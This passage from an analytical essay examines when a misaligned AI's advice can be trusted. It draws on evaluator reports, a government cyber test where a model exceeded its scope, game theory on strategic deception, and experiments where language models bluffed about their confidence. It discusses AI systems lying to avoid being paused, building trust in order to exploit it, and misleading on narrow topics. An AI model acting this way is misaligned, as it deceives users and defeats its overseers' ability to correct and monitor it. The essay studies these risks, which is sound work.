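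METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Evaluators have since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person METR team. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it would let outsiders see it and report their reasoned conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within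 an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A company's right to redact affects some reports more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Such disclosure keeps readers from mistaking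 a partial record for a complete one, but they still have to take the conclusions on trust.

They would also have to trust METR's methods, and evaluators have few established ones. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. This is a strong reason to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers could find mistakes that an evaluator and a developer had both made. Publication matters more now that METR works inside both companies, because a blind spot in its methods could affect its verdicts on both.

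### What governments learn and pass on

Some governments test models themselves. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on Claude Mythos 5. It had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse disabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report.

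A public body had publicly reported what a named model had done, which is about as firm as public knowledge of a model's conduct gets. But the tests offered only indirect evidence of how the model would behave when advising a customer.

Legislators also hear from evaluators. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems. METR published the full written testimony.

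Developers also address legislators, and they have a stake in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents of Claude hacking outside organisations were best explained by a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. The four incidents that Anthropic investigated did involve a misconfiguration. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. That does not settle why the models acted as they did once online. To a legislator who could not inspect the transcripts, the company's account of its own model was also cheap talk.

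Governments may also withhold what they know. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but was not releasing it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). People outside the government could not see what the framework required of a model, or whether its evaluations would reveal anything about the model's aims.

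### What reaches the listener

Many sources, including AI companies themselves, have publicly made the general claim that AI systems may be misaligned. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents. Anyone who follows the news could know this and expect others who follow it to know it too. Surveys would be needed to measure how much this has affected ordinary users' trust.

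People hear far less about any one model, and what they hear tends to be a single word. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, highlighted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A user who hears only the new rating would probably find it reassuring, even though it reflects an increase in assessed risk.

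Hardly anyone is in a position to know whether a model is misleading someone at a given moment. The detailed account of monitoring in Anthropic's risk report concerns internal use, and much of that monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that the model keeps working during the check. Measures that can block a model in advance, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and protection of the model's weights, mainly restrict what the model can do. A customer would not learn from them that the model's advice was false.

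The second step of the credibility argument, that the audience knows the AI's interests diverge from its own, is therefore weakest when misalignment is well concealed, which is when the argument most needs it. Public knowledge supports a general wariness, which lowers trust in honest and misaligned models alike. To discount a misaligned model's claims in particular, listeners would need a finding about that model, and the developer may not have one if the misalignment is well concealed.

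### What a public finding adds to private suspicion

When people have to act together, it also matters what each of them believes about the others. Suppose two departments of an organisation use the same AI system, which is in fact misaligned, and each considers dropping it. Much of their joint work runs through the system, so a department that drops it alone loses 3. If both drop it, each gains 2. A department that keeps the system gains and loses nothing. If it puts the chance that the other will drop the system at q, dropping it is worth on average

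2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3,

which is negative unless q is at least 0.6. Each department will therefore drop the system only if it is at least 60% sure that the other will.

Now suppose that each department has private evidence strong enough to convince it that the system is misaligned, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has such evidence too. A department without evidence would keep the system, so each puts the chance that the other drops it at 40% at most. Dropping the system is then worth at most 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1 to each department. Neither drops it, though both believe it is misaligned and would be better off dropping it together.

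Then an evaluator presents the same evidence to both departments at one meeting. Neither learns anything new about the AI, but each learns what the other knows. Each can now reasonably be more than 60% sure that the other will drop the system, so both can drop it. They might still both keep it if each expects the other to. A recommendation to stop using it by a certain date would help by giving them a shared expectation.

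Sending the evidence to each department separately might not work, even if one of them knew that both had received it. Suppose the evaluator writes to both in confidence and tells only the first that the other has a letter too. The second department still thinks there is just a 40% chance that the first has the evidence, so it keeps the system. The first department foresees this and keeps the system as well, even though it knows that both departments know the AI is misaligned.

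Common knowledge would remove every doubt of this kind, but it is hard to achieve because someone may always have missed the meeting. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a weaker standard. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it that strongly, and so on without end. The paper also shows that a fact is common p-belief if an event occurs that always leads everyone to believe, with probability at least p, both that the event has occurred and that the fact is true. This removes the need to check each level separately.

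Suppose the evidence appears in a bulletin that each of the two departments reads with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Whenever both have read it, each is 90% sure that the other has, so it is common 0.9-belief that both have read the evidence. That is above the 0.6 they need, so both can drop the system. When the evidence was private, it was only common 0.4-belief that both had read it.

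Larger groups need a more reliable announcement. Suppose several departments read the bulletin, and dropping the system pays off only if all of them do it. With five departments, each reader is 0.9⁴ = 66% sure that the other four have read it, which is enough for them to drop the system. With six, the figure falls to 59%, which is too low, so they keep it. If each department reads the bulletin with probability 0.99, up to 51 can act together.

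Monderer and Samet also showed that an equilibrium under common knowledge remains an approximate equilibrium when the relevant facts are common p-belief with p close to 1. So the credibility argument doesn't fail merely because people are never certain what others know. The more serious difficulty is that a finding about a concealed misalignment may never become public, or may reach people one at a time under confidentiality agreements.

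METR could publish its conclusions about research at Anthropic even though it had to withhold most of the best evidence. If an evaluator published a verdict of misalignment in the same way, two departments that trusted the evaluator could coordinate on it without seeing the evidence, but the redactions would make it much harder for anyone to judge independently whether the verdict was right.

A listener's own belief is often enough. The manager deciding whether to go ahead with a plan could reject the system's advice without anyone else's agreement, because the gain or loss depended only on the plan and the manager's decision. If a department loses L by dropping the system alone and gains G when both drop it, each must be at least L/(L + G) sure that the other will drop it too. A backup system that cut L from 3 to 1 would lower this threshold from 60% to 33%. Both departments could then act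 on their private evidence, because a 40% chance that the other had it too would be above the threshold. If a department lost nothing by dropping the system alone, it would not need to consider the other at all.

One party's belief is also enough when that party can decide for everyone. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers without needing them to agree or even know about the test results.

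## How a truthful record can hide divergent interests

Few users of an AI system have read an evaluator's report on it. Most trust the system because it has been right before. The manager from the earlier example could likewise judge the system by how the plans it called good turned out. How much such a record reveals depends on how a misaligned system would have behaved over the same period.

Say the manager begins 80% sure that the system is honest, then checks 100 of its answers and finds them all true. If a misaligned system would lie in one answer out of 50, it would have only a 13% chance of giving 100 answers without a lie, so the manager's confidence should rise to about 97%. But a misaligned system might lie only about one important matter that has not come up yet. It would then be as certain as an honest system to give 100 true answers, so the manager should still be only 80% sure.

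### Building trust in order to use it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker can show reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel used the model to explain how long relationships can work without binding contracts. The theory also covers situations in which a speaker benefits from exploiting a good reputation.

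A hostile sender also needs credibility, because a lie only influences a listener who believes it. In Sobel's game, the honest sender always tells the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) summarises the result for a sender with opposed interests, which sometimes tells the truth to invest in its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. The choice depends largely on the stakes. Suppose a lie today would gain the sender 1 but end the listener's trust, and the sender expects a chance to gain 20 next month. It does better to tell the truth today. If every later matter is as small as today's, it has much less reason to wait.

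Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study secret intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) describes a wartime case in which German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and went on transmitting to Moscow in the network's name. Some of the reports were accurate and important, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got word to Moscow that the Germans controlled the transmitters. His warning reached Moscow separately from the reports, and checking more of the accurate ones would only have made Moscow more trusting.

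### An experiment with a decisive fifth round

Ettinger and Jehiel tested whether people use this tactic and whether others see through it. Their subjects, mostly students in Paris, played a game of 20 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round the sender saw a state, either 0 or 1, that was hidden from the listener, and sent a message about it. The listener then picked a number between 0 and 1 and earned more the closer it was to the true state. Afterwards the listener learned whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

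One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the listener's number was from the state. Listeners knew these proportions and that the human senders lied about half the time overall, but they did not know which kind of sender they faced. In the main version, they also did not know how the human senders were paid.

The listener's distrust is the distance between the message and the number the listener picks. A listener who sees a 30% chance that the message is false does best with a distrust of 0.3. A human sender earns the square of the listener's error times the weight of the round. Computer senders never lie, so one lie exposes a sender as human, and a rational listener then ignores that sender's messages and picks 0.5.

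The table compares the equilibrium, in which everyone correctly anticipates everyone else, with a simpler way of reasoning. The distrust figures are for a listener who has heard only true messages so far.

| Round | Chance that a human sender who has not yet lied lies now, in equilibrium | Listener's distrust, in equilibrium | Listener's distrust, assuming humans lie at random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
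| 1 | 48% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Both listeners grow more trusting for four rounds, but their trust diverges in the fifth. Of 1,000 senders, 200 are computers and 800 are people. In equilibrium, about 690 of the people lie at least once in the first four rounds. The other 110 reach the fifth round with a clean record, and all of them lie in it. The listener therefore faces 310 senders with clean records, 110 of whom are about to lie, so the listener's distrust is 110/310, or about 0.35.

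The simpler listener assumes that each human sender decides whether to lie by tossing a coin in every round. Then only 50 of the 800 people (one in 16) would still have a clean record, and only 25 of those would lie next. That makes the probability of a lie 25/250, or 0.10. This listener correctly estimates how often people lie overall, but is wrong about when they lie.

In equilibrium, a human sender gains nothing by waiting to lie. A sender who tells the truth for four rounds and lies in the fifth earns 0.29 from the truthful rounds and 2.09 from the lie, for a total of 2.38. A sender who lies in the first round also earns 2.38 over the five rounds. Against the simpler listener, a sender who waits earns 4.41.

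In equilibrium, 14% of people would tell the truth until the fifth round and then lie. In the experiment 28% did, which made these deceivers more numerous than the truthful computers. That could not happen if listeners understood the senders' strategy, because they would believe the opposite of what they heard in the fifth round, and a hostile sender would then do better to tell the truth. But the tactic worked, and senders who used it earned an average of 3.61 over the first five rounds, compared with 2.92 for those who lied earlier.

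After four true messages, listeners' distrust was about 0.29 in the fifth round, almost the same as in the fourth. The model that Ettinger and Jehiel fitted to the results predicted 0.5. Of these listeners, 57% grew steadily more trusting through the fifth round, and only 24% became warier in that round. The wary listeners earned 6.95 out of a possible 9 over the first five rounds, and the trusting ones earned 6.15. Ettinger and Jehiel could account for most of their results by assuming that a quarter of the players reasoned strategically and the rest reasoned like the coin-toss listener.

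Cutting the share of truthful computers to 10% should have reduced deceivers to 7.5% of human senders, but they stayed at about 25%. Doubling the weight of the fifth round should have made the tactic more common, but its use fell to 19%, close to the 18% that equilibrium predicts for that version. When the game ended after the fifth round, only 5% of senders used the tactic, and neither the equilibrium nor the fitted model explains why. So people do not reliably find this form of deception even when it would earn them more, and the 28% should not be read as a general rate.

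### Telling listeners what hostile senders want

In another variant, Ettinger and Jehiel gathered all the players in one room and read out the instructions, including how the human senders were paid. This made it common knowledge, or as close to it as a laboratory can get, that four in five senders wanted the listeners to be wrong.

It made little difference at first. The share of deceivers was lower, at 19%, but in the first two plays they still earned 3.75 and 3.86, compared with 2.98 and 2.57 for senders who lied earlier. Only 25% of the listeners whose senders had clean records became warier in the fifth round, about the same as in the main version. From the third play on, the deceivers no longer had a clear advantage.

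Listeners learned from being deceived. When they knew the senders' interests, 57% of those who had already met a deceiver became warier in the fifth round, compared with 16% of those who had not. In the main version, where listeners did not know the senders' interests, the figures for the last two plays were 30% and 3%. Knowing what the senders wanted seems to have helped people understand the deception after they had fallen for it.

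The credibility argument requires more of listeners than this kind of knowledge. The Paris listeners knew the interests of hostile senders in general but not whether they faced one. To protect themselves, they also had to work out that a hostile sender would save its lie for the fifth round. Most did so only after losing money. They could play again, but an organisation that follows an AI system's advice on one irreversible decision would not have that chance.

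The listeners' task was easy in one way, since they knew in advance which round mattered most. Someone using an AI system may not know which question a misaligned system would find worth lying about. But the listeners were students playing for a few euros, and a government or company making a large decision would presumably take more care.

### When nobody can check the answers

The Paris listeners found out after every round whether they had heard the truth. Much advice can never be checked like this, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) asked what rational listeners would learn from an endless series of messages if they never observed the truth and were unsure of the sender's motives.

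In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, a sender receives a stream of clues about whether the true state is 0 or 1, and each clue is right 75% of the time. An honest sender passes every clue on, so in state 1 three quarters of the messages are "1". A malevolent sender, who wants listeners to be wrong, reverses every clue, which produces the same mixture in state 0. Cheng and Hsiaw call this mirroring. However many messages a listener hears, 75% ones could mean either that the state is 1 and the sender is honest, or that the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent.

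Two listeners might both start out considering the two states equally likely, while one gives the sender a 70% chance of being honest and the other gives a 30% chance. After a very long series of messages, three quarters of them "1", the first listener will be about 70% sure that the state is 1 and the second about 70% sure that it is 0, even though both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs.

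A sender who wants the same action whatever the facts can use a simpler method, which Cheng and Hsiaw call mimicking. The sender ignores the clues and says "1" at random three quarters of the time. This sender is like the AI system that always called the plan good, except that its one answer is spread over thousands of messages. A listener who starts with even odds on the state and trust h ends up with a belief of 1/(2 − h), the same as the manager's after a single answer. In a 2022 version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw showed that this holds in general, with the same long-run outcomes as a game in which a sender who knows the state speaks only once. In this model, a long record of plausible answers that nobody has checked is therefore no better than a single answer from a sender who knows the truth.

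The 2022 version also found that listeners can end up worse off than if they had all ignored the sender. This is possible because listeners in the model can overestimate the sender's honesty.

Letting listeners pay to find out the truth does not make the senders in the model more honest. Only some listeners pay for a check, and some of those did not need one. Limiting the sender to one message can help. A malevolent sender will then tell the truth by accident a quarter of the time, by reversing a clue that was wrong, whereas over many messages such accidents average out. Cheng and Hsiaw show that a policymaker unsure of the sender's motives might therefore allow one message instead of an unlimited number.

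Mimicking has been compared to the behaviour of doctors who take payments from drug companies, prescribe expensive branded drugs more often than their colleagues do, and tell patients that this is in their interest. The comparison fits the model but does not test it, because patients may follow such advice for many other reasons, including habit and the effort of finding another doctor.

### How language models behave as senders

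*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) puts a language model in the position of a sender with a reputation to manage. A user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to do it. The agent gets the fee whether or not it succeeds. It knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either high or low confidence. The user is unsure how honest or how capable the agent is, and she sees how it performs only if she hands over the task.

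Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff by claiming high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation. When the user hands over a task only after a high-confidence report, an agent that would keep her trust after a failure bluffs on every hard task. An agent that would lose her trust after one failure bluffs on every hard task only if it cares enough about the present fee. Otherwise it bluffs on some hard tasks, and does so more often the more honest and able the user believes it to be.

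In the Paris game, one lie proved that a sender was dishonest, because the honest senders never made mistakes. Even honest AI systems make mistakes, so a dishonest system's lies can be mistaken for errors. If honest systems were wrong in 5% of their answers and misaligned ones in 7%, a wrong answer would raise a user's suspicion of misalignment from 20% to only 26%.

Arghal and colleagues then told a language model its true chance of success on each task and let it choose what to report. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. In settings where the theory predicted a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them. It underestimated the user's trust, putting the chance that she would accept a high-confidence report at 68% on average, when she was certain to accept. A model that judged its users better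 would have had reason to bluff more.

The effect persisted on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It overstated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 inside the game. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

A formula simulated the users, so the experiment does not show how people would react, but it does allow an exact estimate of the harm. The model's reporting eliminated 68% of what users could have gained from an honest agent. Even if users knew exactly how the model reported and responded to its reports in the best possible way, 71% of that loss would remain. They would recover only about a fifth of the possible gains, because they would still lack the information the model never gave.

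Another benchmark, from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable picture. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played the sender in Crawford and Sobel's original game and sent 39,569 messages in total. The prompt gave each model the state and a bias and explained the payoffs. With a bias of 0.12, equilibrium allows only two distinct messages, but the models mostly stated a precise number, the true state plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest hardly changed what they did.

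Those numbers carried far more information than the equilibrium permits. They scored about 0.82 on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full disclosure), compared with 0.18 for the equilibrium. But the scores are calculated for a listener who has learned from many past messages how the models exaggerate and who subtracts the bias. A council that believed the engineer was unbiased would act on the inflated figure.

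The more capable models could be vague. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The less capable models almost never did. Vagueness would have brought no advantage in this set-up, because the listener could undo the exaggeration, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do where vagueness did help. In the Confidence Game, bluffing did bring an advantage and the model bluffed, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that the advantage was the reason. In both, the prompt supplied the incentive, so neither is evidence that a model has hidden aims of its own.

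### When reputation keeps a sender honest

Under some conditions, a misaligned system that benefits from continued use would lose more than it gained by lying to its users. Suppose a system gains 1 every time a user consults it, and that after each answer there is a 95% chance that the user will come back. It can then expect 19 more consultations. If the user detects every lie and leaves for good, lying benefits the system only when the lie gains it more than 19. Many commercial relationships are probably like this, with frequent dealings of similar size and results that the customer soon sees.

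If the user detects only one lie in ten, lying is worthwhile for the AI when the lie is worth more than 1.9. If the outcome never comes to light, any gain is enough. A single lie worth 100 outweighs the loss of 19 further consultations even if detection is certain. Quick checks do little about a lie that achieves its purpose first, such as a false assurance that persuades operators to give a system control over its own monitoring.

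The calculation also assumes that the system values each consultation for its own sake, as a salesman values repeat business. The hostile senders in Paris gained from a listener's trust only by eventually betraying it, so concern for their reputation could delay their lies but not prevent them. A misaligned AI might be of either kind, or it might value continued use for some purposes and a single large deception for others.

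Concern for reputation can also keep honest advisers from saying what they think. In Morris's example, an unprejudiced social scientist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism but fears that saying so will look racist. The adviser may recommend the policy anyway to keep the listener's trust on later questions. In Morris's model, advice that a biased adviser would favour lowers the speaker's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. If advisers care enough about the future, the listener learns nothing from either honest or biased advisers. An honest AI system with good reasons to think a particular restriction on AI useless would face the same difficulty.

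Listeners can influence how much is at stake. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a repeated game in which the decision-maker may have a hidden bias and the adviser must judge whether to trust it. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement for both starts with small decisions and moves to larger ones, because a biased decision-maker has reason to behave well while more important decisions lie ahead. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes have to be and the faster they grow. Giving an AI system gradually more important work could have a similar effect on its conduct. But good conduct under such an arrangement is weak evidence of good intentions, because even a biased party has reason to behave well until the last and largest decision.

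## Misalignment confined to a few topics

A system can have an excellent record without ever waiting for a better moment to deceive, because a record is an average over many topics. A partially misaligned system shares its users' interests on most topics and departs from them on a few. It has no reason to lie about most topics, so its good conduct there is no evidence of how it behaves on the others.

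### How hard a narrow fault is to find

Suppose an AI system gives true answers on 99% of topics and always misleads on the other 1%. A user who checks 50 answers on topics picked at random has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding nothing wrong. The user would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching the fault. A user who initially thought such a fault was 20% likely should still consider it 13% likely after 50 clean checks, and about 1% likely after 300.

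Most users check the answers they happen to need rather than a random sample of topics, so they may seldom check the topics on which the AI misleads. If those topics account for one everyday question in 10,000, a user who checks 300 everyday answers has only a 3% chance of checking a misleading one.

The fault is also hard to see in the system's overall record. An honest system that makes random mistakes in 1% of its answers would have about the same accuracy. Over 10,000 answers spread evenly across topics, each system is right about 9,900 times. On the topics where the misaligned system misleads, it gets all 100 answers wrong, while the honest one gets about one wrong. If a mistake does 1,000 units of harm on those topics and 1 unit anywhere else, the honest system's mistakes do about 1,100 units of harm and the misaligned system's do 100,000.

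### Topic, direction and size

If an evaluator announces to everyone that the system misleads on 1% of topics, but cannot say which, the system's misalignment becomes common knowledge, as the credibility argument requires. But as with the system that lied in one answer out of 50, listeners still don't know which answers to doubt, so the system keeps nearly all of its influence, including on the topics where it misleads.

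The council in the flood example knew that its engineer was biased, and it also knew the bias's topic (flood spending), direction (toward more spending) and size (0.1). A listener can know any one of these three details without knowing the other two.

Suppose the manager knows that a misaligned system would mislead on this topic, but not whether it would push for the plan or against it. Half of misaligned systems always say "good" and half always say "bad". If there is a 70% chance that the system is honest, either answer is right with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85%. The manager needs to be 80% sure, and so goes ahead on hearing "good". Had the manager known that a misaligned system would favour the plan, "good" would have been only 77% reliable, and the manager would have rejected the plan. A misaligned system that wants the plan adopted therefore benefits from the manager's uncertainty about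 which way it would push.

With the payoffs used earlier (a gain of 1 from a good plan and a loss of 4 from a bad one), the manager's average gain is 0.125 when the manager doesn't know which way a misaligned system would lean. It would be 0.175 if the manager always knew.

When a sender's wishes change with the facts, the receiver can instead do better without knowing the sender's bias, as Li and Madarasz found. An engineer with a known bias of 0.3 could tell the council nothing. But if the engineer is equally likely to want 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little, there is an equilibrium in which the council spends 0.34 on hearing "low" and 0.66 on hearing "high". The council's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.058. The two possible biases distort each word in opposite directions, so both words still carry some information.

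### An expert who can be vague but cannot lie

Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, found that not knowing the direction of the expert's bias hurts the listener when the expert's statements have to be true. Unlike in pure cheap talk, the expert must report a range that contains the true figure, but can make the range so wide that it reveals nothing. An AI system that quotes only genuine documents, but chooses which ones to quote, is in a similar position.

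If the council knows that the engineer wants more spending, it can assume that the lowest figure in any range the engineer reports is the true one, and spend that amount. An engineer who reports "between 0.4 and 0.6" gets 0.4, so the engineer's best choice is to report a range that starts at the true figure. The council therefore learns the true figure without knowing how large the engineer's bias is.

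This reasoning fails if the engineer might want the council to spend either more or less than the right figure. An engineer who knows that the right figure is 0.4 but wants 0.5 can report "between 0.4 and 0.6", and so can one who knows that it is 0.6 but wants 0.5. A council that finds the two cases equally likely spends 0.5, which is what either engineer wanted.

The table applies Mezzetti's formulas for a scale without end points, with every bias in the stated range equally likely. The range has the same width in each row.

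| Possible biases | Listener's average error | Share of experts who get exactly the action they want |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.10 | All |
| −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | None, apart from the unbiased |

The listener does best in the bottom row, where the average bias is largest. Mezzetti concludes that decision-makers should prefer experts with a strong and obvious leaning, and that experts should hide which way they lean. As a suggestive example, Mezzetti mentions that in 2003 the US government chose Colin Powell, a reputed moderate, over the administration's known hawks to present its evidence on Iraqi weapons to the United Nations. Li and Liu also found, in their own model, that an expert would not volunteer a conflict of interest. A misaligned AI would have the same reason to hide its leaning.

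### Advice on several questions at once

An AI system usually advises the same person on many questions, and a speaker who would exaggerate on each one may still give useful advice about how they compare. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, give the example of a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy one and does not care which. Praising one product lowers the customer's opinion of the other, so the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better. Each product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. Without advice, the customer expects a quality of 1/2 and buys half the time. When told which product is better, the customer expects its quality to be 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time, so both sides gain.

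Comparisons can work even when the speaker cares more about one question than the other. In another of their examples, a news network wants its audience to take two political scandals seriously, but cares four times as much about the bribery scandal as about the spying scandal. The audience can allow for the network's priorities by treating "bribery is worse" as weak evidence about bribery. The estimates below follow from their set-up, in which the seriousness of each scandal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

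| The network's message | Audience's estimate for bribery | Audience's estimate for spying | Value to the network (4 × bribery + spying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| "Bribery is worse" | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| "Spying is worse" | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The network does equally well with either message, so it has no reason to lie. But the audience can keep the network indifferent only if it knows the four-to-one ratio. If the network actually weighted bribery three times as heavily as spying, it would do better to send "spying is worse" whatever the facts, and its message would carry no information. Diehl and Kuzmics proved that such equilibria are fragile in this way.

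Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that comparisons can still work in two cases where the listener is unsure of the speaker's motive. In the first, the speaker knows about more questions than there are possible motives, as when a salesperson may favour either of two companies but knows about three products. In the second, the listener is almost certain of the motive. A speaker with an unexpected motive then makes the same recommendation every time, which sways the listener the way the speaker wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh connect this with a finding that Fox News had a large influence on voting when few viewers expected it to have a conservative bias. A misaligned AI that nearly everyone took to be honest would be in the same position as the speaker with the unexpected motive.

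Many questions are linked, so a conflict of interest over one can make an AI system's advice on another unreliable. Suppose operators ask a system whether a program it runs has a bug. The system and the operators both want bugs fixed. A fix is worth 1 to the system, but it would lose 10 if the operators paused it, which they will do if they think a pause is more likely than not to be justified. If a bug would raise that probability from 10% to 60%, the system will deny the bug, even though it wants the bug fixed. If a bug would raise it only to 40%, the system can admit the bug.

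Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that links of this kind limit what a sender can convey. An earlier version, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explains that sender and listener always agree on some combination of questions, but news about that combination usually also changes the listener's mind about the disputed matter. When the conflict is large, that matter outweighs everything else for the sender, so it says whatever helps its side of the dispute. Levy and Razin proved that with a large enough conflict, informative equilibria exist only by coincidence, and a slight change in the sender's priorities or in the probabilities of different states destroys them.

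*Pandering to Persuade* (Che et al.) describes a milder case. An adviser and a decision-maker agree on which project is best, but the adviser is more eager than the decision-maker to see a project go ahead. This distorts the adviser's recommendations, because some projects are easier than others to justify over doing nothing.

The optimistic result about comparisons and the pessimistic one about links rest on different assumptions. The seller and the news network want the same thing whatever the facts, while what Levy and Razin's sender wants depends on the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that as the bias of such a sender grows, its gain from giving a false comparison shrinks towards zero. Even a slight reluctance to lie would then keep the comparison honest. An AI system trained to avoid false statements might be reluctant enough, but its listeners would still have to know its priorities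 to interpret what it told them. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) reaches the related result that the sender's priorities, but not the listener's, affect which equilibria are possible.

### Whether a misaligned AI's aims are predictable

A defender of the credibility argument could reply that listeners can guess which topics are affected. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, including survival, unchanged goals and more resources. If this claim, called instrumental convergence, is true, a misaligned system would probably exaggerate the case for giving it computing power, keeping it running and supervising it less, whether its final goal was to make paperclips or calculate digits of pi.

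Listeners would then know both the topic and the direction of the bias. If they knew that all the misleading topics lay within a certain tenth of the whole range, 29 random checks there would give them a 95% chance of finding the fault, compared with about 300 checks across the whole range. They could also believe advice that went against the system's suspected interests. If the system had to back its claims with genuine evidence, Mezzetti's result suggests that listeners wouldn't need to know the size of the bias.

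In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tested the claim by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But Gallow found three general tendencies: to choose options that leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to choose options that allow more choices later. To illustrate the last tendency, suppose the agent can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others. It takes today's prize only if it wants that one most, so it waits nine times out of ten.

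Keeping its choices open can lead an agent to risk its survival, however. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If its desires are random, it will usually play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. Gallow also objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because of what they would have to give up. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* likewise separates these two claims in Bostrom's statement of the thesis.

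Of Gallow's three tendencies, desire preservation is the most useful for a listener to know about, because it is a reason to distrust a system's advice on whether to retrain it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this tendency in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal to fail at.

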